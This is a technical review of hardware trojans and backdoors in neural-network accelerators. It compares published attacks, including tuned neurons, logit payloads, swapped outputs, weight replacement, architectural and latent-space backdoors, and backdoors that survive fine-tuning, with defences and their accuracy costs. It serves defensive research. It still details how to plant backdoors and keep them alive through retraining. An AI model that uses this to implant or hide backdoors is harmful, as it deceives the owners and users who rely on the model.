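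The gain was larger against an attacker who searches for the worst combination of bits. To bring ImageNet accuracy down to 0.1%, the level of guessing among 1,000 classes, the attack needed:

| Network | Flips after ordinary training | Flips after Hessian-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13 | 31 |
| ResNet-50 | 11 | 29 |

Against Rowhammer, this difference could determine whether an attack succeeds, since Pranto and colleagues put the practical limit in secure memory at fewer than 10 to 20 flips. It matters much less against a trojan, because the 30 weights that Warnecke and colleagues replaced would contain 240 bits in an 8-bit network, and their trojan could set every bit freely. Pranto and colleagues also measured only the loss of accuracy, which is the aim of an untargeted attack. *T-BFA* found that an attack sending every image to one class needed only a seventh as many flips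 as the untargeted attack to bring accuracy down to 10%, so resistance to an untargeted attack may overstate the protection against a targeted one.

Other recent attacks also suggest that retraining offers limited protection. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that flipping only sign bits fully or largely bypasses representative defences against bit flips. *BitHydra* (2025) makes language models produce extremely long answers. After three rounds of fine-tuning, meant to move the critical bits elsewhere, answers still averaged more than 1,775 tokens (pieces of words). Clipping the weights to their original range was ineffective on Qwen1.5 and Llama-3 and helped only partly on DeepSeek-R1.

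No change to the weights protects a network against a payload that acts after the weights have been applied. The networks in *FINN-Tro* were binarised in every layer, and the trojan still reduced their accuracy to chance.

### The most vulnerable layers

Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025), in *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, measured how much the payload's position matters. They built accelerators for three compact networks, MobileNetV2, ShuffleNetV2 and GhostNet, and trained the networks on greyscale images of German traffic signs. The trojan altered one processing element at a time, which is a small unit that carries out one kind of calculation. Several of these units share the work of most layers, and some handle only the centre of the image, where the sign is.

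| Layer attacked | What the payload did | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4–9% |
| Convolutional | Made a multiplier less precise | 4–14% |
| Batch normalisation | Made a multiplier less precise | 5–11% |
| Fully connected | Made a multiplier less precise | 5–9% |
| Max pooling, image centre | Returned the smallest value instead of the largest | 16–35% |
| ReLU6 | Let outputs leave the range from 0 to 6 | 68–91% |
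| Classification | Returned the smallest value instead of the largest | 100% |

Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest of several neighbouring activations. ReLU6 is ReLU capped at 6. The classification layer picks the class with the highest score.

The ranking compares payloads of different severity. A slightly imprecise multiplier is a much milder payload than a reversed comparison, and a trojan that wrote arbitrary numbers into a convolutional layer might do as much harm as one in ReLU6. The figures do show that ordinary networks tolerate small arithmetic errors without special training. Training with out-of-range activations might make a network less sensitive to the ReLU6 payload, but Sun and colleagues didn't try it. They relied on spare processing elements and majority votes, which the owner can't add.

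Training cannot make the network withstand a payload in the classification layer. The payload reverses the comparison, so the layer outputs the class with the lowest score and the network misclassifies every image it would otherwise have classified correctly.

### Adding to a logit

A payload that changes a logit acts just before the network compares the logits to pick a class, so the only protection is how far the correct class's logit exceeds that of the attacker's class. Everything in this part is inferred from the published descriptions of the payloads, and I found no tests of it.

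Let s_y be the score of the correct class and s_t the score of the attacker's. If the payload adds a fixed amount B to s_t, the attacker's class overtakes the correct one when

B > s_y − s_t.

Amgain and colleagues set B to 1.1 times the largest logit they saw on a few clean images. Suppose that logit is 10, so B is 11, and a triggered image scores 10 for the correct class and 1 for the attacker's class. The correct class leads by 9, but the payload adds 11 to the attacker's score, raising it to 12, and the attack succeeds.

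If the owner multiplies all the weights and biases of the last layer by 4, the scores become 40 and 4. The network's answers stay the same because every score grows by the same factor, but the lead grows to 36. The payload raises the attacker's class score only to 15, so the attack fails.

A larger factor protects more images. With a factor of 1,024, any lead above about 0.011 in the original network is enough to protect an image, so there is little need to train for larger leads. If the device also uses the scores to judge the network's confidence, software that receives the chip's output would have to divide them by the factor.

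On an integer chip, the multiplication may change only the stored scale, as with the rescaling of hidden neurons, so it would not affect a payload that adds to the integers. In a binarised network, the weights can't grow at all. The owner could instead give the last layer four copies of each input neuron, which would make every sum four times as large. The trojan in *FINN-Tro* adds 255, which would overturn a lead of 70 but not the resulting lead of 280. The layer that feeds the last one would then need four times as many neurons.

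#### The other reading of the payload

The description by Amgain and colleagues can be read in a second way. They write that the payload puts the bias into the exponent field of the logit, and their circuit adds a number to the exponent. Adding n to the exponent multiplies the logit by 2ⁿ, so with n = 11 the attacker's logit becomes 2,048 times as large.

Rescaling is useless against this payload. If the owner multiplies all the scores by c, the attack succeeds when

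2ⁿ · c · s_t > c · s_y,

and c cancels out. Shifting the scores works better. The owner subtracts the same constant from every bias in the last layer, large enough to make all the scores negative. This also leaves the answers unchanged. Multiplying a negative score by 2,048 pushes it further below zero, so the payload now drives the attacker's class away from first place.

The table applies both changes to the example. Each cell gives the score of the correct class, the score of the attacker's class, and the result.

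| Payload | Original | Scores × 4 | Scores − 20 | Scores × 4, then − 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1: right | 40, 4: right | −10, −19: right | −20, −56: right |
| Adds 11 | 10, 12: wrong | 40, 15: right | −10, −8: wrong | −20, −45: right |
| Multiplies by 2,048 | 10, 2,048: wrong | 40, 8,192: wrong | −10, −38,912: right | −20, −114,688: right |
| Swaps the two scores | 1, 10: wrong | 4, 40: wrong | −19, −10: wrong | −56, −20: wrong |

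An owner who doesn't know which interpretation is correct can therefore multiply first and shift afterwards. Amgain and colleagues report 100% success for the one-neuron attacks, which suggests that the experiments used plain addition. With cross-entropy, the errors of all the classes on an image add up to zero, so ordinary gradient descent does little to move the average logit away from its starting value near zero. If one of ten classes scores 10 and the average is zero, the other nine average about −1.1. The attacker's class would then have a negative score on many triggered images, and multiplication would fail on them even without a defence.

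Both changes rely on the attacker having fixed the payload before seeing the new last layer. Otherwise the attacker could add a larger amount, or subtract from the exponent, which moves a negative score towards zero.

The shift can also make a payload more damaging. One payload in *FINN-Tro* subtracts 255 from the score of a single class and replaces any negative result with zero. On CIFAR-10 it was the mildest of the three payloads, lowering accuracy from 84.2% to 78.8% when it stayed active. But if the owner has made every score negative, the payload raises that class's score to zero, the highest of any class, and the chip assigns every image to that class.

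### Swapping two logits

The remaining payload in *FINN-Tro* swaps the scores of two classes, and no choice of weights can defend an ordinary classifier against it. If the network correctly classifies an image of class y, s_y is the highest score. Swapping s_y with the score of class t makes t's score the highest, so the chip reports t, however the network was trained. Training for a wider lead does not help, because the swap gives class t the same lead.

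The measured results are close to what this predicts. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, the swap lowers accuracy on only two, so a perfect network would get every image of those two wrong and score 80%. If a network is equally accurate on all classes, its accuracy should fall to no less than 0.8 times its former value, which is 74.4% for MNIST and 67.4% for CIFAR-10. *FINN-Tro* reports 74.7% and 69.0% with the swap permanently active. The small excess may come from images of one swapped class that the network used to mistake for the other, since the swap corrects those.

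An owner can defend against swapped outputs only by dropping the rule that each output stands for one class. The owner could instead train the network to produce a ten-bit code word for each class, with one output per bit. Trusted software that receives the chip's outputs would then find the closest code word. Swapping two outputs changes at most two bits, and the software can correct two wrong bits if any two code words differ in at least five places. Twelve such code words exist, enough for the ten classes in CIFAR-10 or MNIST. Raising or lowering a single output changes only one bit, so the same code would also correct the errors from those payloads.

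This is another untested derivation. The network's own mistakes would use up part of the allowance for wrong bits, and a trojan designed to alter three or more outputs could exceed that allowance. The chip would also have to return all its outputs. The accelerators in *FINN-Tro* pick the winning class on the chip, so the owner cannot correct the outputs first.

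## Accuracy costs on image benchmarks

A defence that changes the weights affects every image the device processes, so the owner pays for it even if the chip has no trojan. Let A(W) be the clean accuracy of a network with weights W, and let W′ be the weights after the defence. The accuracy cost is

C = A(W) − A(W′),

measured in percentage points on the same network and the same test images. A negative cost is a gain.

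### Choosing the baseline

If an attacker has already altered the network, A(W) could mean its accuracy before or after the alteration. On ImageNet, the original VGG-16 of Amgain and colleagues had an accuracy of 71.6%. The attacker's alteration lowered this to 69.3%, and fine-pruning lowered it further to 69.1%. Fine-pruning therefore accounts for 0.2 points of the 2.5-point total loss. The accuracy losses below use the altered network as the baseline, because that is the network a deceived owner has.

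Comparing a defended network with the original network from a different set of tests can make an accuracy loss look like a gain. On GTSRB with VGG-16, the original network had 94.7% accuracy in the one-neuron tests and 98.0% in the three-neuron tests. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy in the three-neuron test from 97.1% to 96.7%, which is still two points above the original network in the one-neuron tests.

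### Fine-tuning and pruning

Amgain and colleagues tested four defences on every network. The accuracies below are for the one-neuron attack with an optimised square, in per cent.

| Dataset | Network | Original | Altered | Fine-pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with triggered images | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 98.9 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
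| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 92.2 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 87.8 | 90.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 69.1 | 72.9 | 67.0 | 54.1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 65.6 | 63.7 | 57.8 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 54.0 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy the least, by at most 0.8 points. Fine-tuning with triggered images added reduced it by 1.4 to 5.5 points on the three datasets with small images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the share of misclassified images rose from 7.4% to 12.9%, and the attack still succeeded every time.

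CLP lowered ImageNet accuracy by 15.2 points with VGG-16 and 9.7 points with ResNet-18. The method includes no training that could recover the lost accuracy. A gentler setting would remove fewer channels, but it would also be less likely to remove the tuned neurons.

On ImageNet, plain fine-tuning raised accuracy over the original networks by 1.3 points for VGG-16 and 4.1 points for ResNet-18, which suggests that the originals were not fully trained. The ResNet-18 result fits this explanation well, since fine-tuning brought accuracy almost exactly to the 69.8% reached by the standard weights in torchvision, a public software library. The explanation is less convincing for VGG-16, because the original network already matched the 71.6% reached by its standard weights.

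A defence's accuracy loss can be missed if the baseline network is undertrained. With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, fine-tuning with triggered images gave accuracy 3.8 points above the baseline but 2.2 points below fine-tuning on clean images alone. Fine-pruning ended 11.9 points below clean fine-tuning. For any defence that involves training, a fairer baseline would be the same network after an equal amount of ordinary training.

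The other results are less regular. In the three-neuron test on ImageNet with ResNet-18, fine-tuning left accuracy at 64.8%, although it had added six points in the one-neuron test. CLP raised the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network from 91.1% to 93.3%, above the original 92.9%. This is odd because CLP only removes channels. In both one-neuron tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, CLP and fine-tuning with triggered images ended at identical accuracies (87.1% and 88.7%), which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Amgain and colleagues describe the variation between their five runs as negligible, so different training settings are a more likely explanation for the irregularities than chance. Either way, a difference of a point or two between defences in these tests means little.

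In the 2017 experiment by Liu and colleagues, retraining with up to 12,000 images lowered accuracy on MNIST from about 98% to 96%, which doubled the number of errors. The control, a network without a trojan, also lost about two points, so the loss came from the retraining and not from removing the trojan. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller set of images did not represent the full variety of handwriting. Their autoencoder lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on the network without a trojan and by an average of 2.4 points on the ten networks with one.

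### Adversarial training

Clements and Lao proposed adversarial training, but the only available measurements of the accuracy lost to it come from research on ordinary adversarial examples. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The networks come from RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by their resistance to such examples.

On CIFAR-10, where the ranking allows an attack to change each pixel value by up to 8 of 255 levels, clean accuracy averaged 7.6 points below that of an ordinary network with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 levels, the average gap was 8.5 points. Compared with the best ordinary network of any kind, the gaps were 12.0 and 17.9 points, but these partly reflect that network's better architecture.

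Bunzel took the accuracies of the ordinary networks from publications and model libraries instead of training each network both ways, so the gaps only approximate C. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 networks were trained on extra data, which may hide part of the accuracy loss. Individual gaps on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.1 to 15.8 points.

The networks in the trojan experiments are small and may lose more accuracy than average. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 82% to 83% on CIFAR-10 for two recent methods on PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. Bunzel lists an ordinary ResNet-18 at 93.0%, so the loss is roughly ten points.

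Training against larger disturbances lowers clean accuracy more. When one of these methods used pixel changes of up to 10 levels in the later part of training, clean accuracy fell by another 3.2 points, while accuracy under a standard set of attacks rose by only 0.4 points. This is a bad sign for using adversarial training against trojans, because a payload can change a hidden activation far more than a barely visible change to the image would.

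### Costs compared

The abstract of *SafeLight*, the closest match to a defence built for hardware trojans, gives no accuracy cost for ordinary images on an intact chip. The recovery it reports is on compromised chips.

The next table brings the costs together. For Amgain and colleagues, the ranges cover all three versions of the attack. Negative numbers are gains.

| Defence | Cost on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 (points) | Cost on ImageNet (points) | What the networks contained |
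|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (Amgain and colleagues) | −2.4 to 3.2 | −6.8 to 0.0 | Neurons tuned for a hardware trojan |
| Fine-pruning (Amgain and colleagues) | −0.2 to 3.7 | −1.7 to 5.9 | Neurons tuned for a hardware trojan |
| Fine-tuning with triggered images (Amgain and colleagues) | 0.0 to 5.5 | −4.5 to 2.3 | Neurons tuned for a hardware trojan |
| CLP (Amgain and colleagues) | −2.2 to 5.5 | 8.3 to 16.6 | Neurons tuned for a hardware trojan |
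| Retraining (Liu and colleagues) | About 2, MNIST only | No test | A trojan in the weights, or none |
| Autoencoder (Liu and colleagues) | 1.0 to 2.4, MNIST only | No test | A trojan in the weights, or none |
| Adversarial training (Bunzel) | 7.6 on average, CIFAR-10 only | 8.5 on average | No trojan |
| Rescaling neurons by powers of two | 0 in floating point, by calculation | 0 in floating point, by calculation | No test |

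### What an average hides

A small drop in average accuracy can hide a large drop in one class. If all 43 classes in GTSRB were equally common, a network that began to misread every stop sign would lose only 2.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. Most owners would accept that loss if they saw only the average.

An average loss in accuracy can hide a much larger loss in one class. *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) describes an attack that misuses logic locking, a protection that makes a circuit work properly only with a secret key. The attacker chooses a key that disturbs a single neuron. In one network with ten classes, accuracy on the targeted class fell by 78.6 points, while the other nine classes changed by between −5.9 and +1.0 points, so the average loss over all ten was 9.4 points. Nobody has shown that a defence does the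 same, but pruning also switches off individual neurons, and the accuracy losses that Amgain and colleagues report are averages over all classes.

Fine-pruning may also reduce accuracy on rare images. Some of the neurons it removes may respond to genuine but unusual scenes, such as a sign half covered in snow, and accuracy on a test set with few such images would barely drop.

The size of the test set limits what an owner can detect. With n independent test images and a true accuracy p, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

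√(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 92.6% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images has a 95% margin of error of about half a point in either direction. With only 100 images, the margin is about five points, roughly the drop in accuracy that the more damaging defences cause. ImageNet's usual test set has 50 images per class, so at 70% accuracy the margin for a single class is about 13 points. Testing the network with and without the defence on the same images reduces the uncertainty in the comparison, because the two versions make many of the same mistakes, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about kinds of images that the test set lacks.

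### Number formats, data and computing

All the networks of Amgain and colleagues use 32-bit floating-point numbers, whereas many small accelerators use integers. In the traffic-sign network of Warnecke and colleagues, quantisation alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, more than most of the fine-tuning costs in the table. A defence can make that loss larger or smaller, because it changes the weights that the chip rounds. The cost that matters to the owner is therefore

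A(Q(W)) − A(Q(W′)),

where Q is the quantisation that the accelerator uses. Amgain and colleagues did not measure it.

Even chips that use the same number format can compute different results. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) give the example of a sum whose exact value is 1. One Nvidia graphics processor computes 0.99999994 and another 0.99999905 because they add the terms in a different order. Such differences hardly affect average accuracy, but they can change how an image is classified when the network gives two classes almost equal scores. The team altered networks to produce such a near-tie for a chosen image, so that different processors classified it differently even though none had been tampered with.

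Fine-tuning worked far better against this attack than against tuned neurons. A single training step on clean data left 6.0% of the backdoors working in a vision transformer, 0.3% in ResNet-18 and none in EfficientNet. One step should change accuracy very little, but for each number of steps Möller and colleagues report only the surviving backdoors, not the clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy also doesn't measure the data and computation a defence needs. Fine-tuning needs labelled images, which an owner may not have. CLP needs none, but it reduced accuracy the most on ImageNet. Adversarial training needs much more computation. If the search for a harmful change takes ten steps, each weight update requires about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one.

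### Networks and defences without measurements

None of the accuracy losses in the table were measured on a language model, a speech recogniser or a system that locates objects in video. The results may not carry over, because a language model has no single equivalent of clean accuracy. Its owner would have to measure how well it predicts text and performs a range of tasks, since fine-tuning on one kind of text can preserve some abilities while weakening others.

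Nobody has measured how much accuracy a network loses under several defences that might work better than fine-tuning: resetting the first layer, penalising extreme activations and training the network to output code words. Each could lower accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point or make the network unusable. An owner could measure the loss without a compromised chip, because the test needs only ordinary images.

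## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An owner can measure how much a defence reduces accuracy using only ordinary images, but measuring its protection also requires an assumption about the attacker. The most important assumption is whether the attacker can still change the trojan or the network after the owner finishes retraining, because a defence that stops a fixed trojan may give no protection against an attacker who can still make changes.

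### Trojans fixed before the owner retrains

The owner has the advantage when the circuit is already in silicon, the attacker never sees the new weights, and the owner can load them without the attacker's software. These conditions are realistic for general-purpose chips such as Google's TPU, which usually exist before the networks they run. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can't rely on a fixed circuit, so they made their own trojan programmable.

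An attacker might design a fixed circuit around an earlier version of a product's network. If the owner trains the next version from new random weights, the circuit monitors neurons that now do something else, but triggers that read pixels or count inferences keep working.

A weak defence fails even when the network's owner moves last. Amgain and colleagues tuned the neurons before applying each of six defences, and they don't mention readjusting the trojan before they measured the attack. The one-neuron attacks still succeeded every time. To benefit from moving last, the owner has to change the network far more than fine-tuning does, for example by resetting whole layers or training from scratch.

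### Attackers who know the method

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except its secret key. The equivalent attacker here knows the owner's procedure and settings but not the random choices, such as the starting weights, the neurons picked for a reset or the shuffled order of the neurons.

Keeping these choices secret helps only if the attacker can't build a trojan that works against nearly all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a defence that adds random noise to the input. The device runs the network on several noisy copies of an image and averages the outputs, so a change to the image that is much smaller than the noise has little effect on the result. An attacker who knows the strength of the noise can make a larger change without knowing the noise values for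 any particular image.

The same reasoning applies to the untested defences against tuned neurons. One is a training penalty that stops any image from driving a neuron beyond cQ, where Q is the neuron's largest activation on clean images. An attacker who knows c can tune the neuron to respond to the square at just under cQ, so the penalty is zero from the start and produces no gradient. A circuit that reads only exponents can distinguish the square from clean images only if a power of two lies between Q and cQ. This is always true if c is at least 2, and for a smaller c the attacker can rescale the neuron to make it true. The owner would have to set c close to 1, where the penalty also damages ordinary neurons.

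Random resets are harder to get around. Resetting half of the expendable neurons stops the three-neuron circuit 87.5% of the time. An attacker who expects this could tune seven neurons and let the circuit fire if any one of them still responds, which raises its chance of survival to 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99.2%. But a single neuron in a deeper layer doesn't separate triggered and clean images perfectly, so this trojan would also fire on some ordinary images. Each tuned neuron also lowers the network's accuracy somewhat, and a second round of resets would remove all seven. The attacker could avoid the resets by tuning neurons that the network needs, because these never appear on the owner's list. That would probably lower accuracy even more, and an owner with a reliable baseline might notice the drop.

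If the owner shuffles the neurons, the attacker can monitor a whole layer instead of one neuron. In Amgain and colleagues' synthesised designs, the one-neuron trojan covers 71.3 square micrometres. Sixty-four complete copies, one for each channel in the first layer, would take up about 0.16% of their ResNet-18 accelerator but 4.8% of their compact VGG-16 accelerator. These copies couldn't rely on the sign bit, because ordinary neurons are positive on many ordinary images. The square would have to produce a larger activation than any ordinary neuron ever does, which would require more conspicuous weights.

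### Networks built to survive retraining

An attacker who supplies the network can also prepare it for retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that gradient descent, the method behind fine-tuning, never changes it. The rebuilt network computes the same function as the original. It has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor. Its weights w satisfy

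∇ℓ(w) = 0

for every error measure ℓ, so each training step moves the weights by nothing.

The construction uses a form of error correction that preserves the network's function when any single weight changes. The gradient measures how the network's error responds to a slight change in each weight alone, so it is zero for every weight if no single change affects the outputs. Similarly, in a majority vote among three matching copies of a yes-or-no signal, flipping one copy doesn't change the result.

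The proof assumes that the attacker chooses the network's structure as well as its weights, and that the owner only runs gradient descent on it. The error must also depend on the weights only through the network's outputs. Weight decay breaks this condition because it shrinks weights whatever the outputs are. The theorem also doesn't cover pruning, resetting neurons or distillation into a new network. An owner who fine-tuned the attacker's network on new data would see no improvement, which should raise suspicion. An attacker might protect only the neurons that signal the trigger and leave the rest trainable, but the theorem concerns whole networks.

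Training from new random weights would remove this protection if the owner also used an ordinary architecture, but it may not be enough if the owner keeps the attacker's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) describes a trigger detector hidden in the structure of a network, on an added connection from the input image directly to a late pooling layer. Fixed operations along this connection, with no trainable weights, respond to a checkerboard of three by three pixels. The detector adds almost nothing for ordinary images, but the checkerboard produces a value large enough to swamp the layer's normal activations.

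The team compared the architectural backdoor with two backdoors stored in the weights, using VGG-11. When they discarded all the weights and trained the network again on photographs of 12 celebrities, both weight backdoors disappeared but the architectural one survived. Adding the checkerboard trigger cut accuracy to about an eighth, roughly the level of guessing, and one network classified every triggered example as Will Smith. The team trained each kind of network 50 times, so a lucky run can't explain the result.

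This attack works only if the owner reuses the attacker's architecture. It needs a path from input to output without trainable weights, because training could otherwise cancel the detector's effect. The attacker also can't target a chosen class, since the rest of the network treats all classes alike. Bober-Irizar and colleagues say that an owner can reject any architecture with such a path, or search for components that behave unusually. Taking the definition of a standard network from a trusted library should avoid the problem.

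The experiments ran entirely in software. A hardware trojan that read the detector's output would have a trigger signal that retraining can't change, and its payload could choose the output class. This combination is hypothetical, but it means an owner who trains from scratch should also check the architecture.

A newer attack hides a backdoor in features the network needs. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) amplified a direction in the activations that a trained network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested the attack on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. They report that fine-pruning, clipping the weights and adding noise to them could not remove the backdoor without making the network unusable. They conjecture, but don't prove, that no practical test can distinguish the altered network from a clean one.

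This backdoor needs no special chip. If a hardware trojan read a similar signal, resetting expendable neurons wouldn't remove that signal. But a direction in the network's activations can involve many neurons, so the trojan's circuit would probably have to be much larger than one that monitors one to three neurons.

### Manufacturers who alter the network after the handover

Amgain and colleagues consider an owner who downloads an already altered network and an owner who trains a clean network that the manufacturer alters on receipt. Nobody inspects the clean network, because the owner trusts its origin.

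Retraining a clean network before handing it to the manufacturer does not protect it, because the manufacturer can apply the same attack procedure to whatever network arrives, using its weights and a small set of sample images. The only manual step Amgain and colleagues mention for a new network is giving the automated process the tuned neuron's location.

An owner who downloads an altered network and retrains it then has to send the result to the manufacturer, who is the attacker. If a defence had removed the tuned neurons, the manufacturer could tune new ones. The published tests leave out this step. The omission did not affect the results for the six defences tested, because none of them removed the neurons, but it would matter for a defence that did.

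The owner's best defence is to act last, by loading the final weights without the manufacturer's help. An owner who has to hand over the final weights can still check whether the finished chip computes the original network. Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify the weights inside a returned chip, but comparing its outputs with the original network's may be enough. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, measured accuracy has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which is smaller than any accuracy loss the alteration caused on that dataset.

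Comparing logits would be more sensitive than comparing accuracy. The owner runs the same ordinary images through the original software and the finished chip, without needing the trigger. On 32-bit hardware, rounding should cause only tiny differences, whereas a changed neuron shifts the logits on every image where its contribution has changed. The chip must return its logits, and for an integer chip the owner would also need an exact simulation of its arithmetic from a source other than the manufacturer.

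The attacker could respond by choosing a neuron that outputs zero on all ordinary images and tuning it so that it still outputs zero on them. The logits would then stay the same until the square appeared. The owner can prevent this by pruning all such neurons before the handover. This removes the places where an alteration would leave ordinary outputs unchanged, though it can't remove an alteration that the manufacturer has yet to make. This reasoning follows from how the attack works and hasn't been tested in an experiment.

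### Trojans that attackers can update in the field

The trojan described by Warnecke and colleagues lets the attacker act after the owner has finished training the network, even if the owner retrains it once the chip is in use. The attack needs two intrusions, one to build a dormant circuit into the chip and one to extract the network from a device in use and load a backdoor calculated for it. Different people can carry out the two intrusions without knowing much about each other's work.

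The team built the trojan into the part of Xilinx's Vitis AI accelerator that loads weights from shared memory. When a request goes to a memory address on its list, the trojan replaces some of the incoming weights with its own before the calculation starts.

The circuit replaces weights on every image. With the new weights, the network contains an ordinary learned backdoor and recognises the trigger, so the circuit doesn't have to detect it. The altered network exists only inside the accelerator, so cryptographic checks on the owner's unchanged file don't detect the change.

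The test network was a VGG-16 for German traffic signs. The team calculated the backdoor from photographs of 30 stop signs in their own city, without using the network's training data. The trigger was a square covering 6.25% of the image. Before quantisation, changing seven weights was enough for a 90% success rate. On the chip, which uses 8-bit weights, they needed 30 changes to reach 78.15%, and the rate levelled off at 83% from about 40 changes onwards. Accuracy stayed at around 94%, the same as for the clean quantised network, and the trojan added no clock cycles.

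The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the network's parameters, but that seems to be their share of the last layer alone. That layer has 1,024 inputs and 43 outputs, or 44,032 weights, and the team kept all the other layers unchanged. The convolutional layers of a standard VGG-16 contain another 14.7 million weights, so the change affects less than 0.0003% of the whole network.

An attacker who uses a less visible trigger has to change more weights. To reach 90% success before quantisation, the attacker had to change 80 weights when the trigger was a square covering 2.25% of the image, and 617 when the square covered 1%.

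#### What retraining forces the attacker to redo

If new weights make the old backdoor ineffective, the attacker has to extract the new network, calculate a new backdoor, convert it to the chip's format and load it. The calculation takes little effort, as it needs only a few photographs and changes only the last layer. The main difficulty is access. An attacker who has to break into a car or wait for its next service would have to do so again after every retraining, but one with a permanent remote connection would need little extra effort.

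Light retraining may not force the attacker to recalculate the backdoor. Warnecke and colleagues fine-tuned three networks for 20 passes through 4,400 images and inserted a backdoor after each pass. They worked in software and tested four methods of calculating the backdoor. The 12 average success rates ranged from 79% to 92%, and all but one were at least 88%. The paper doesn't make clear whether they reused the original backdoor or calculated a new one each time. If they reused it, the test shows that fine-tuning barely damages a stored backdoor. If they recalculated it, the test shows that fine-tuning doesn't make the network harder to attack again.

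Whether retraining stops the trojan also depends on how the circuit finds its target. The general design compares incoming data with a list, and the team write that the trojan acts only when the original network runs. They suggest relaxing this rule so that a match in the weights' most significant bits is enough. The circuit they built instead identifies its target by memory address. A retrained network with the same layers, compiled in the same way, would probably occupy the same addresses, so this circuit would still replace weights.

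Training from scratch could then expose the trojan. The circuit replaces whole 16-byte memory lines, each holding 16 8-bit weights, so changing 30 weights could bring in up to 480 old ones, about 1% of the last layer. The old values would still nearly fit a slightly fine-tuned network, but in a newly trained one they would be wrong on every image, which might lower accuracy enough for the owner to notice. The team didn't test this.

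Warnecke and colleagues also suggest changing the order in which the device sends weights to the accelerator. The trojan would then put its weights in the wrong places, though the owner still wouldn't know it was there. If the new order is permanent, an attacker with access to the device can read that order along with the new weights. Choosing a new order every time the device starts would be stronger, if the attacker doesn't control the software that chooses it.

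On an ASIC, the attacker can't enlarge the trojan's memory after manufacture, so a network that needed more replaced weights than the memory can hold would defeat the trojan. But even with 100 replaced weights, the team's trojan added less than 1% to each type of logic resource they counted, so the attacker can build in plenty of spare memory. An attacker who can rewrite an FPGA's bitstream doesn't face this limit.

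### What a fair test requires

A fair adaptive test lets the attacker respond to the defence in every way that the supply chain allows. For hardware trojans, this leads to the following requirements:

1. The attackers know the defence and its settings, and redesign the trojan to survive it. They may also switch to a different trigger or payload.
2. The test specifies who moves last. If the manufacturer receives the defended network, the attackers may alter it again.
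3. The testers set limits in advance on the trojan's area and power and on the loss of clean accuracy, so that the attackers can't win with a trojan that any customer would notice.
4. The defender makes new random choices in every run. If a trojan fails in all of five runs, it could still survive as many as 45% of the possible choices, at 95% confidence. Lowering this limit to 5% takes 59 runs.
5. The testers measure how many triggered images the defended network classifies correctly as well as how many end in the attacker's class.

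Apart from the small adjustment for fine-pruning, Amgain and colleagues didn't adapt their attack to the defences, and they state that they weren't trying to create one that defeats all future defences. The lack of adaptation makes no practical difference for the six defences they tested, because an attacker who wins without adapting can also win when free to adapt. But the tests don't show how easily the attacker could recover against a defence that does remove the tuned neurons.

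Warnecke and colleagues came closest to testing a defence against an adaptive attacker. They tried plain fine-tuning, and it failed whichever way they inserted the backdoor. No retraining, pruning or recalibration method described so far has passed a test that meets all five requirements. Somebody may have tested a purpose-built defence this way, but the attack papers discussed here don't report such a test.

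### The case for checking the hardware

Swarup Bhunia, a co-author of the tuned-neuron attack, told Help Net Security that an effective defence can combine verifying the finished silicon, to find even the smallest malicious change, with monitoring the device for anomalies while it runs. He expects that tracking the network's internal behaviour can be "very effective" against backdoors and other security problems.

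The order in which the manufacturer and the owner act supports his view. A manufacturer can alter a network after the owner has retrained it, but can't alter an ASIC after the owner has inspected it. Monitoring continues while the device is in use, so it can also respond to a trojan that someone updates in the field.

Verifying the silicon and monitoring neuron activations both have practical problems. Amgain and colleagues doubt that ordinary hardware tests can find their trojan, so verifying the silicon would need something stronger, such as imaging the chip. Warnecke and colleagues say that monitoring neuron activations may help but adds significant overhead. They call for a trusted production facility for security-critical uses.

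Monitoring only inputs and outputs doesn't seem to be enough. Amgain and colleagues tried two such detectors, STRIP and BBCaL, on the complete system with the trojan active. The chance that a detector rated a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one ranged from 0.37 to 0.60, where guessing would give 0.5.

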